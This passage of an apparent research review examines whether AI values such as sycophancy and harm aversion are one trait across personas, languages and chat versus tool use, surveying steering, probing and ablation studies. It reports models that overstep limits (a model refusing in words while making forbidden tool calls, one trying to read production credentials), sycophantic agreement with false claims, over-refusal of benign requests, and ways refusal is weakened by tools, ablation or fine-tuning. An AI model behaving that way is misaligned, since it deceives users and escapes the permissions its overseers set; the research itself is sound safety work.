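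The default persona's position varies across languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a vector from the contrast between the assistant and five roles at the far end of the axis, in languages with different amounts of training data. Its average cosine with the English vector was 0.92 for high-resource languages and 0.71 for low-resource ones. Its average length fell from 17.5 to 8.9, so the assistant and the distant roles are about half as far apart in low-resource languages. A value could look weaker in such a language partly because the default persona is less distinct there.

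A persona's position on the axis is a single number, so it can't replace a direct comparison of values. A ghost and a swindler might be equally far from the Assistant but differ greatly in honesty. On ordinary chat data, the main directions of variation between personas together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

### One value with additions, or several mechanisms

We can explain the overlap between these vectors in two ways. The model may have one benevolence mechanism, with each context adding something of its own, such as keywords or a readiness to play a part. Or it may have several mechanisms that resemble one another because they developed from similar text. We can't tell which from the geometry, because we can write the vector for any context $k$ as $v_k = c + u_k$, with a common part $c$ and a remainder $u_k$, whether or not $c$ corresponds to anything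 the model uses.

Some evidence suggests that much of the default character persists in role-play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in a Gemma model that produce the Assistant's characteristic traits when researchers steer with them. On average, these features were active in 82% of samples from the Assistant and 57% of samples from role-played characters. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and each of the four characters. We would expect this overlap if personas were additions to the Assistant, though a feature can be active without affecting the response.

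Training experiments suggest that traits can also attach to particular personas. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which two kinds of characters, such as helpful and dismissive ones, respond differently to the same trigger. The Assistant mostly picked up the behavior of the characters who resembled it. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. One set of stories could therefore teach a model different responses for different personas. This evidence is behavioral, so a single mechanism that takes the persona into account could also explain it.

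Values that come from training may also withstand challenges better than role-played ones. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a role-played character who backed down when challenged about the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. Under the same pressure, models with emergent misalignment stood by their false claims about half the time. These claims concern facts, but a similar test would work for values. If a model abandoned a prompted commitment to honesty under pressure but kept its default commitment under the same pressure, the two commitments would have at least some different causes.

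*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and a co-author, 2026) suggests a possibility between the two readings. It concludes that a model computes refusal at one stage and that a gate in the late layers controls whether the refusal is expressed. It also concludes that treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses its dependence on the persona. A value could then have the same source in every persona while its effect depends on the persona. This fits the refusal results across languages, where the same direction seemed to operate in English and Tajik despite very different refusal rates.

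The measurement that would best separate the readings is to remove the common part and the remainders in turn, and to measure the value in each context every time. They predict different results:

| Part removed | One value with additions | Several related mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Common part | The value largely disappears in every context | The value weakens in some contexts and persists in others |
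| Remainder for default responses | Wording changes, but the value stays | The value falls by default but not when prompted |
| Remainder for prompted responses | Role-taking changes, but the value stays | The value falls when prompted but not by default |

Researchers would have to estimate the common part from several contexts and test it on a persona left out of the estimate. Averaging over many personas should cancel most of what is peculiar to each. Han and colleagues' method of removing one vector from another would not be enough, because the "unique" part of the prompted vector can still contain much of the value, as it does in the toy example. Removing a random direction, and separately the direction for a different value, would show whether the effects were specific to the common part.

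Removal also suits default values better than steering upward, because a model that already expresses a value strongly has little room to express it more. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in two models. All nine traits related to work as an agent, including being ethical and collaborative, scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. Han and colleagues also found that steering raised values less when they started with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.66 for default vectors. A small rise in such cases is weak evidence of whether the vector matters to the model.

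The choice of layer could also bias the test. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers, whereas Han and colleagues mostly steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B near the middle. Removing a value's representation in the middle layers might suppress the value in every persona because the personas' mechanisms have not yet diverged. Repeating the removal at each layer would show whether the value still has a common cause near the output, or whether the personas share only an earlier input to separate mechanisms.

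## Sycophancy as several behaviors under one name

A single value may appear in different kinds of behavior as well as under different personas. Researchers use *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to put pleasing users ahead of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four behaviors that studies have measured under that name: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and accepting how they frame a request for advice. These behaviors could all come from one tendency or from four separate ones.

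### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors: *sycophantic agreement* (repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5), *genuine agreement* (repeating a true claim) and *sycophantic praise* (flattering the user, as in "You are brilliant"). The researchers wrote conversations about arithmetic and simple facts, varying whether the user's claim was true and whether the response included praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion, because otherwise a model that agreed with a false claim might not have known the answer.

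For each behavior, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the end of the response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers but only about 0.07 at layer 25. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

The model may not use two directions separately even if their cosine similarity is low. Later layers might add them together, and then steering along either one would change both behaviors. Steering tests this directly, but researchers have to steer both behaviors, one at a time. If steering agreement leaves praise unchanged, praise may be hard to change by any means. Steering praise rules this out if it changes praise and leaves agreement unchanged. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a *double dissociation*. Baez,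 Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, describe it as the gold-standard evidence that two cognitive processes are distinct.

The table gives Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
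| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement can change independently. The evidence on the two kinds of agreement is weaker, because the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims and almost always agreed with true ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement only upward and genuine agreement only downward. A single feature controlling both could have produced the same results. Strengthening it would have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and weakening it would have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already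 near zero.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on harder questions, where it agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so steering could raise or lower both rates. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Steering toward genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The effects were still selective, but small. In longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering with the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes per conversation.

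### A confound with truth

Sycophantic and genuine agreement also differ in whether the answer is true. A toy model with one feature for agreeing with the user and another for stating the truth shows how much this difference could explain.

| Response | Agreement | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Correct disagreement | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 0 |

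The direction for each kind of agreement is its row minus the average of the other three rows. This gives (2/3, −2/3) for sycophantic agreement and (2/3, 2/3) for genuine agreement. These directions are at right angles, even though the agreement feature contributes equally to both. In an earlier layer that does not yet represent whether the answer is true, the second number would be zero in every row and the two directions would be identical. The fall in cosine from 0.99 to 0.07 might therefore mean only that the model represents whether the answer is true by layer 25.

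The toy model also reproduces the selective steering. Suppose it scores each possible answer by adding $a$ if the answer matches the user's claim and $t$ if the answer is true, then gives the answer with the highest score. It agrees with a false claim when $a - t > 0$ and with a true claim when $a + t > 0$. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raises $a$ and lowers $t$ by the same amount, so $a - t$ rises and $a + t$ stays the same. Steering against genuine agreement lowers both by the same amount, so $a + t$ falls and $a - t$ stays the same. Each behavior changes without the other, even though the same feature, $a$, makes the model defer to the user in both cases.

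Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering remained selective after they removed the directions for the other behaviors. The toy model would pass that test too, because its two directions are at right angles. A better test would find a direction for agreement in general, by averaging over true and false claims, and steer along it where neither behavior is near its limit. If the model has a single agreement feature, both kinds of agreement should change.

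Other evidence suggests sycophancy and falsehood are hard to separate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for sycophancy with those that matter most for lying about facts. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the comparison found these heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably track truth and not what the user thinks. The contrast between sycophantic and genuine agreement has the same weakness.

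### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement further. In their *factual* subtype, the model corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the model gives in and agrees with the claim. In the *opinion* subtype, the model takes a neutral position on a strong opinion, then endorses that opinion after the user objects. They drew the objections in both subtypes from the same ten phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and balanced the length of conversations with and without sycophancy.

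To compare the subtypes, they tested how well a probe and a steering vector for one subtype worked on the other. They also plotted the activations using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each.

| Model and behavior tested | AUROC, own probe | AUROC, other subtype's probe | Steering range, own vector | Steering range, other subtype's vector |
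|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 points | 64 points |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 points | 82 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 points | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 points | 19 points |

Whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions are one trait may depend on the model. In Gemma, the two subtypes are nearly interchangeable, and their steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, the cosine similarity is −0.11, much less transfers between the subtypes, and the plots show more separation between them.

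The probe results may partly reflect wording. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma and 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama. Gemma often gives in with a phrase like "You are absolutely right", whether the subject is the Nile or museum curation, so a probe that detected this phrase would transfer well. Testing the word-based classifier on the other subtype would show how much of the transfer could be due to wording. The steering results are harder to attribute to wording alone, since the vectors changed how often the model gave in.

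### Three reasons to agree

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They wrote system prompts for a person who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval, one who agrees to avoid conflict, and one who is neutral. Gemma-2-9B played each person in 948 situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report.

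The replies were hard to tell apart. A language-model judge correctly identified which of five system prompts had produced each reply 57.8% of the time (the fifth prompt was for a person who resists social pressure). A probe on the activations distinguished the three sycophantic modes perfectly, but the activations came from the last token of a prompt that described the persona, so the probe only had to identify which description was in the prompt.

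Jain and colleagues also compared the neutral persona with the three modes. Its activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of cases, but its replies most often resembled the approval-seeking mode (54.2%). They conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally but ingratiating in its replies, and suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible.

The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The neutral persona has its own system prompt ("You are a thoughtful and balanced person..."), so it isn't the model's default state. Its activations formed a cluster that was nearest to the conflict-avoidant one but didn't overlap with any of the modes. The neutral replies were about equally similar to all three modes, with average cosines between 0.61 and 0.65. They were also much less sycophantic, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the modes. The contrast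 between 84.7% and 54.2% does show that the nearest mode can depend on whether researchers compare activations or text.

The approval-seeking, conflict-avoidant and warm modes have distinct representations but rely mostly on the same components. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to the neutral persona's activations recovered 98% of that mode's effect on the output, so its representation is compact. Of the 96 attention heads the researchers tested, none mattered more for the approval-seeking mode than for the other two, and none mattered more for the conflict-avoidant mode, while 26 mattered more for the warm mode. Even removing the ten most important heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

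The three modes also share a dominant direction, which the researchers interpret as general sycophancy. But they found it by subtracting the same neutral activations from all three modes, which itself creates some similarity. The direction might also represent playing a character with a strong personality. Comparing it with activations from the persona who resists social pressure would help rule that out.

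To check that the modes don't depend on persona prompts, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or recognition, or an angry opponent. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting anger or talk of promotion. The original probe, trained on the persona prompts, did no better than chance (33.3%) at layer 18 until the researchers standardized the two sets of activations separately. Its accuracy then reached 58.3% at that layer and 81.7% at layer 22. This is better evidence that prompted and situational sycophancy have something in common, although the persona descriptions and the scenarios also mention similar feelings and pressures.

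### How finely to divide a trait

A fine enough contrast will divide any behavior, just as the objection Kim considered divides emeralds into African and non-African. For example, in Baez and colleagues' study, a probe distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00 in Gemma, the model in which either subtype's vector steered both subtypes. Another probe did almost as well on conversations where Gemma did not give in, so both probes were probably detecting whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion.

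Some separations don't even reflect a real difference in topic. When activations have more entries than there are examples, a direction can separate the examples under almost any labeling. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. With 52 examples from Qwen2.5-1.5B, their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find it but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best result on new questions was 0.58 for this model and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same method perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from those without one, so it could find a strong direction where one existed.

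All three studies that divide sycophancy tested on held-out examples, which guards against this kind of error. It doesn't rule out results that come from differences in topic or wording between the classes, because the held-out examples will have the same differences. Controlling for them requires matched content, a comparison with a classifier that sees only the text, and tests on new topics.

A division is worth making if it matters to the behavior, just as Polger and Shapiro require a difference between two corkscrews to be relevant to pulling corks. In practice, an intervention that works on one subtype should work less well on the other. By this standard, factual and opinion sycophancy are close to one trait in Gemma and at least partly separate in Llama. Treating them separately also helped somewhat in Llama, where two vectors with separate strengths lowered factual sycophancy to 9%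 and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths give researchers more settings to choose from.

Even a clean double dissociation would not rule out one trait with several expressions. Suppose a general tendency to please develops in the middle layers, and later layers turn it into agreement or praise. Steering the later layers could change praise alone, but weakening the general tendency would reduce both agreement and praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into their example responses, so their praise direction may represent flattering language rather than whatever leads a model to flatter. To show that agreement and praise are one trait, researchers would have to find a common cause whose removal reduces both, including on topics they had not used to find it.

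Chen and colleagues come closest to finding such a cause, although only for agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified a few early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion. Removing these heads greatly reduced sycophancy but had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. To check that the heads carried the opinion and not just the model's choice of answer, they also swapped the letters on two options in a multiple-choice question. The swap changed the model's answer without any user opinion, and the early heads contributed little to the change.

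The researchers also tested three other formats: questions without answer options, opinions given after the model had already answered, and opinions that described an answer without using any of its words ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). In each, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as in the original format. When the user objected without suggesting an answer ("Are you sure?"), only four of the ten were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues call this a distinct mechanism, but an overlap of four still suggests that the mechanisms share a substantial part, because two random sets of ten from the model's 544 early heads would have only about 0.2 heads in common on average.

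## The same harmful request in chat and with tools

Chen and colleagues varied how users asked their questions, but the model always answered in words. An agent also acts by calling tools, such as a database query or an email function. To refuse a harmful request, it has to say no and also not call the tool. Most safety tests check only what a model says, so they are good evidence about agents only if a model's aversion to harm is the same trait in chat and with tools.

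### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira's example of a model that cited data protection while exporting the data comes from a set of 17,420 runs. The runs covered six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces in fields such as law and finance. In most runs, the user asked for something the rules forbade. One program checked for forbidden tool calls, and another checked the model's final message for a refusal.

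How often a model refused in its final message after making a forbidden call depended heavily on the model and the system prompt. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A prompt that told models to check for authorization before each call lowered the rates to between 1% and 31%, but all six models still had some of these mismatches, 219 in total.

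Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway hypothesis", in which partly separate processes produce text and tool calls, and safety training has mainly changed the text. They acknowledge that behavior can't confirm it. A single process could also explain the behavior, because the tools run before the final message. A model might query some records, see that they are confidential, and only then decline to pass them on. However, the tool descriptions had already warned that the data was sensitive.

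They also argue that safety prompts influence the process that produces text more easily than the one that produces tool calls. But the safety prompt had a large effect on tool calls too, raising the share of runs without a forbidden call in every model, including from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2.

In some runs, the model recognized the problem. In one, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four production credentials, arguing that the tools' access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. A keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 failures in this category, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

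Counts of forbidden calls can also mislead. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's advantage therefore came mostly from using tools less, which may or may not reflect an aversion to harm.

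Agents and chatbots differ in more than refusal. Dong and colleagues compared value profiles, which cover traits such as loyalty and conscientiousness, across multiple-choice questions and agent tasks. In another experiment, they kept the agent tasks and changed only the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. They tested three models, which gave 93 combinations of model and value. In 74% of these, the highest and lowest scores across harnesses differed by more than one point, on a scale where models averaged roughly 5 to 6.6. The same harness could also have opposite effects on different models. OpenAI's Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

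Dong and colleagues compare these gaps with the differences between models' average scores, which were at most 1.25 points. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because averages over many values vary less than scores for single values. Some scores are also identical to two decimal places across different models and harnesses. That would be surprising if each score averaged over many tasks, so individual shifts may be unreliable. Still, the results suggest that "tool use" is several contexts.

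### Five versions of each request

Rodríguez and colleagues looked inside models for the cause of the difference between chat and tool use. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with the functions an agent would need to carry them out. They kept the wording of each request the same and varied the surrounding instructions and tools:

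1. *Chat*: an ordinary assistant prompt, no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose.
2. *Agent prompt*: a system prompt that describes an autonomous agent and urges it to act through tools, but no tools.
3. *Tools visible*: a similar prompt without the urging. The model sees the relevant functions and seven general tools, but the instruction is still to answer in prose.
4. *Tools visible, with urging*: the same, but with the full agent prompt.
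5. *Tool use*: the full agent prompt, the tools, and an instruction to carry out the request with them.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools visible, with urging | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
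| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

In every model, the refusal rate fell from chat to tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusals even when the model was still told to answer in prose. This drop made up 23% to 62% of the total fall, or 35% to 88% with the prompt that urged tool calls. Refusal rates in chat were poor predictors of refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 30% of requests and the other 54%.

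The scoring method changed when tools were added. For the two versions without tools, a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. For the other three, a program checked whether the tested model had called the relevant function. We therefore can't be sure how much of the drop in refusals between the second and third versions comes from the tools. If the program counted a harmful answer in prose as a refusal because it contained no call, the drop would look too small. The change in scoring doesn't affect the later drop from visible tools to tool use, which was from 55.1% to 9.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

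Chat refusal rates may also overstate the models' aversion to harm. The requests were written for agents, so a model in chat often couldn't have carried them out. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count replies that cited only missing tools as refusals, but many refusals gave no reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, these made up 65% of replies to harmful requests. By the same definition, the models refused between 23% and 61% of the *benign* requests in chat. If models seldom refuse benign requests when they have tools, part of the fall in refusals from chat to tools is unrelated to harm.

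The figure for Llama-3.1-8B with tools also depends on the test stopping after one exchange. In a separate test with more requests, the model refused 7.5% of them in a single exchange but 31.6% when it could work over several turns. For most of the other models, the two rates were within about seven percentage points of each other.

A smaller experiment tested privacy instead of harm. In 250 scenarios, the user asked the model to send someone a third party's private details, which the system prompt prohibited. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. Refusals also fell clearly in six of the other models, though by only 8 and 11 percentage points in the two Gemma models. In gpt-oss-20b, the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

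### Harm directions in chat and tool use

Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a harm direction for each setting as a difference in means, then tested each direction on held-out requests. The table shows results for the deepest layer they examined. The last column concerns individual neurons.

| Model | AUROC in tool use, chat direction | AUROC in tool use, tool direction | Cosine between the directions | Correlation of neuron contributions |
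|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Information about harm transfers well between chat and tool use. The chat directions had AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.913 on tool requests, and in four of the eight models they did better than the directions estimated from tool use. The tool directions had AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.941 on chat requests. However, the requests had the same wording in both settings, so a direction that mainly responded to criminal vocabulary would transfer too.

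The directions themselves differed much more across settings, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.71, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for two estimates from the same setting. As in the earlier examples, directions can transfer well even when their cosine similarity is low.

In most models, the chat and tool directions became less alike in later layers. This would make sense if the model recognized harm the same way in both settings and then prepared different outputs. The activations also come from just before the reply, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly the same, so some of the difference in later layers may reflect preparation for a sentence or a tool call rather than different representations of harm.

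It's unclear whether the angle between the directions matters for behavior. Across the eight models, the correlation between the cosine and the fall in refusals is about −0.03. Gemma-4-12B had one of the lowest cosines but the smallest fall, while Qwen3-32B had a fairly high cosine and a large fall. In the privacy experiment, the same correlation is about −0.79, so models with more similar directions tended to lose fewer refusals. Eight models are too few to explain the discrepancy, but the result for harmful requests is a reason not to treat a low cosine as the cause of the refusal gap.

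### Different neurons, but not clearly different heads

Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward neuron $j$ contributes to the harm signal as

$$\Delta s_j = \big(\bar a_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar a_j^{\,\text{benign}}\big)\,(o_j \cdot r),$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the neuron's average activation, $o_j$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and $r$ is a harm direction estimated from both settings together. The second factor is the same in chat and tool use. A neuron's contribution can therefore differ between the settings only if it responds differently to harmful and benign requests in each.

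Contributions in chat had a rank correlation of only 0.11 to 0.45 with contributions in tool use. Within each setting, estimates from separate halves of the requests correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 in the seven models with a conventional architecture, and at 0.72 in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its components.

To test whether these differences have effects, the researchers ranked neurons in four late layers by

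$$q_j = |\Delta s_j^{\text{tools}}| - |\Delta s_j^{\text{chat}}|.$$

This ranking runs from neurons that contribute relatively more in tool use, at the top, to neurons that contribute relatively more in chat, at the bottom. The researchers ablated up to 8,000 neurons from each end by setting their activations to the average for benign requests, then measured the final-layer harm signal on new harmful requests.

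In all seven conventional models, removing the neurons specific to one setting, chat or tool use, had a larger effect in that setting than removing the other setting's neurons or random ones with similar overall contributions. When 8,000 neurons were removed, the effect of a setting's own neurons exceeded that of the other setting's by an average of 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations in tool use and 0.73 to 2.48 in chat, using the standard deviation of this difference across requests. The split was weakest in Qwen3-8B, where a setting's own neurons had the larger effect in both chat and tool use for only half of the requests, compared with 89% in Llama-3.1-70B. The pattern did not hold in gpt-oss-20b.

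The test has no baseline for how much the neurons' contributions differ when the context changes in an unimportant way. The researchers chose neurons whose contributions differed between chat and tool use, and those differences are likely to recur on new requests. Answering in prose and answering in bullet points might also engage somewhat different neurons, but that would not be a reason to conclude that the model has a separate aversion to harm for each format. Repeating the experiment with two styles of chat would show how much of the difference between chat and tool use is specific to tools.

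The researchers found no consistent split among attention heads. In 8 of 28 comparisons across the conventional models, removing the heads chosen for the other setting reduced the harm signal more than removing those chosen for the setting being tested. The two settings may use many of the same heads to bring information about the request to the end of the prompt, then process it with partly different neurons. But other heads can compensate when a few are removed, so the experiment may have missed a split.

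### From recognizing harm to refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and turn that recognition into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that these steps have separate representations, so giving a model tools could change one without changing the other.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared models' refusals in chat and with tools for requests with equal harm readings, where a reading is a request's position along a harm direction. They plotted the chance of refusal against the reading and defined the threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. With tools, models tended to accept requests below the threshold and refuse those above it, but in chat they refused most requests whatever the reading. The threshold was higher with tools than in chat in all eight models, and in five of them the chat threshold was below the reading of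 every harmful request. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in chat and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

Models refused less with tools than in chat even when the harm readings were equal, so lower readings in tool use can't explain the gap in refusals. In the conventional models, 81% to 100% of requests did have a lower harm reading in tool use than in chat, but changing the setting moved activations along most other directions too. The shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles among shifts along 400 random directions. Raising the tool readings to correct for this shift would also raise the refusal threshold in tool use, which would widen the difference between the two settings.

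The best interpretation of these results is that the model recognizes harm in largely the same way in chat and tool use, but needs a stronger harm signal to refuse in tool use. In the earlier Tajik example, by contrast, the threshold was the same but the harm score was lower.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the two steps cleanly, because the harm reading comes from a point where the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide. In tool use, the reading may partly represent a decision the model has already made. It would then predict refusal well regardless of how harmful the request seemed to the model, and the higher threshold would partly reflect only that the model refuses less often. Researchers could avoid this by taking the reading at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found signs of harm even in requests that models accepted. That token comes before the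 instruction to answer in prose or use tools.

Ablating a refusal direction tests the second step more directly, because the outcome is whether the model refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a single refusal direction $r$ from both settings, after subtracting each setting's average activation. They then subtracted $\lambda\,(x \cdot r)\,r$ from each activation $x$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary ablation, and higher values reverse the sign of the activation's component along $r$. They used requests that each model had refused in both settings, and excluded values of $\lambda$ so high that the model could no longer do benign tasks.

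In every model where refusals broke down in both settings, they broke down at a lower $\lambda$ in tool use. Chat refusals often held across the whole usable range of $\lambda$. Where both broke down, the same direction seems to matter in both settings, which is some evidence of a shared cause. The difference in $\lambda$ fits the threshold account, because a request that is well above the threshold in chat can lose more of its signal before the model accepts it. But models rarely accepted harmful requests in chat, so most of the accepted examples used to find the direction came from tool use, and the direction may fit tool refusals better. Rodríguez and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

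The case for one trait depends on the second step, because recognizing harm is not itself a value, and the strength of that case varies by model. Gemma-4-12B still refused 78% of harmful requests with tools, so its behavior fits well with a single aversion to harm that weakens somewhat in tool use. Llama-3.1-8B refused so few that we can predict little about its behavior from the fact that it recognizes harm. In both models, the neuron results suggest that at least part of the mechanism differs between chat and tool use. A more direct test would be to restore the chat signal in tool runs and see whether the refusals return.

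These experiments also turned off the models' reasoning modes where possible. Reasoning might give a model another chance to act on its recognition of the harm, or it might lead the model to justify going ahead, as Claude did when it tried to read the credentials.

### Training on ordinary agent tasks

Rodríguez and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't say which stage of training caused the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira suspect safety training, which mostly rewards refusals in text. Training for agent work is another possible cause. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary examples of web browsing or writing code, then gave them harmful tasks of the same kind. The table shows the results before and after training.

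| Model and type of task | Refused before | Refused after | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 31.8% | 7.9% | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 3.2% | 4.8% | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.2% | 12.7% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 15.2% | 2.6% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 13.7% | 1.5% | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 6.0% | 3.1% | 58.3% | 86.0% |
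| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40.1% | 37.0% | 30.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 19.9% | 3.2% | 50.2% | 77.8% |

The models completed more harmful tasks after training in all eight cases, partly because they had become more skilled. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on benign web tasks, for example, rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. Refusals, which are better evidence of a change in disposition, fell in six cases, including all five with code. The two exceptions were web agents that had refused almost nothing before training.

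How a reply begins seems to matter a great deal. Before training, all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that start carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained web agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task. But its success on benign tasks also fell by more than half, so this result alone doesn't show that the agent could still recognize harm.

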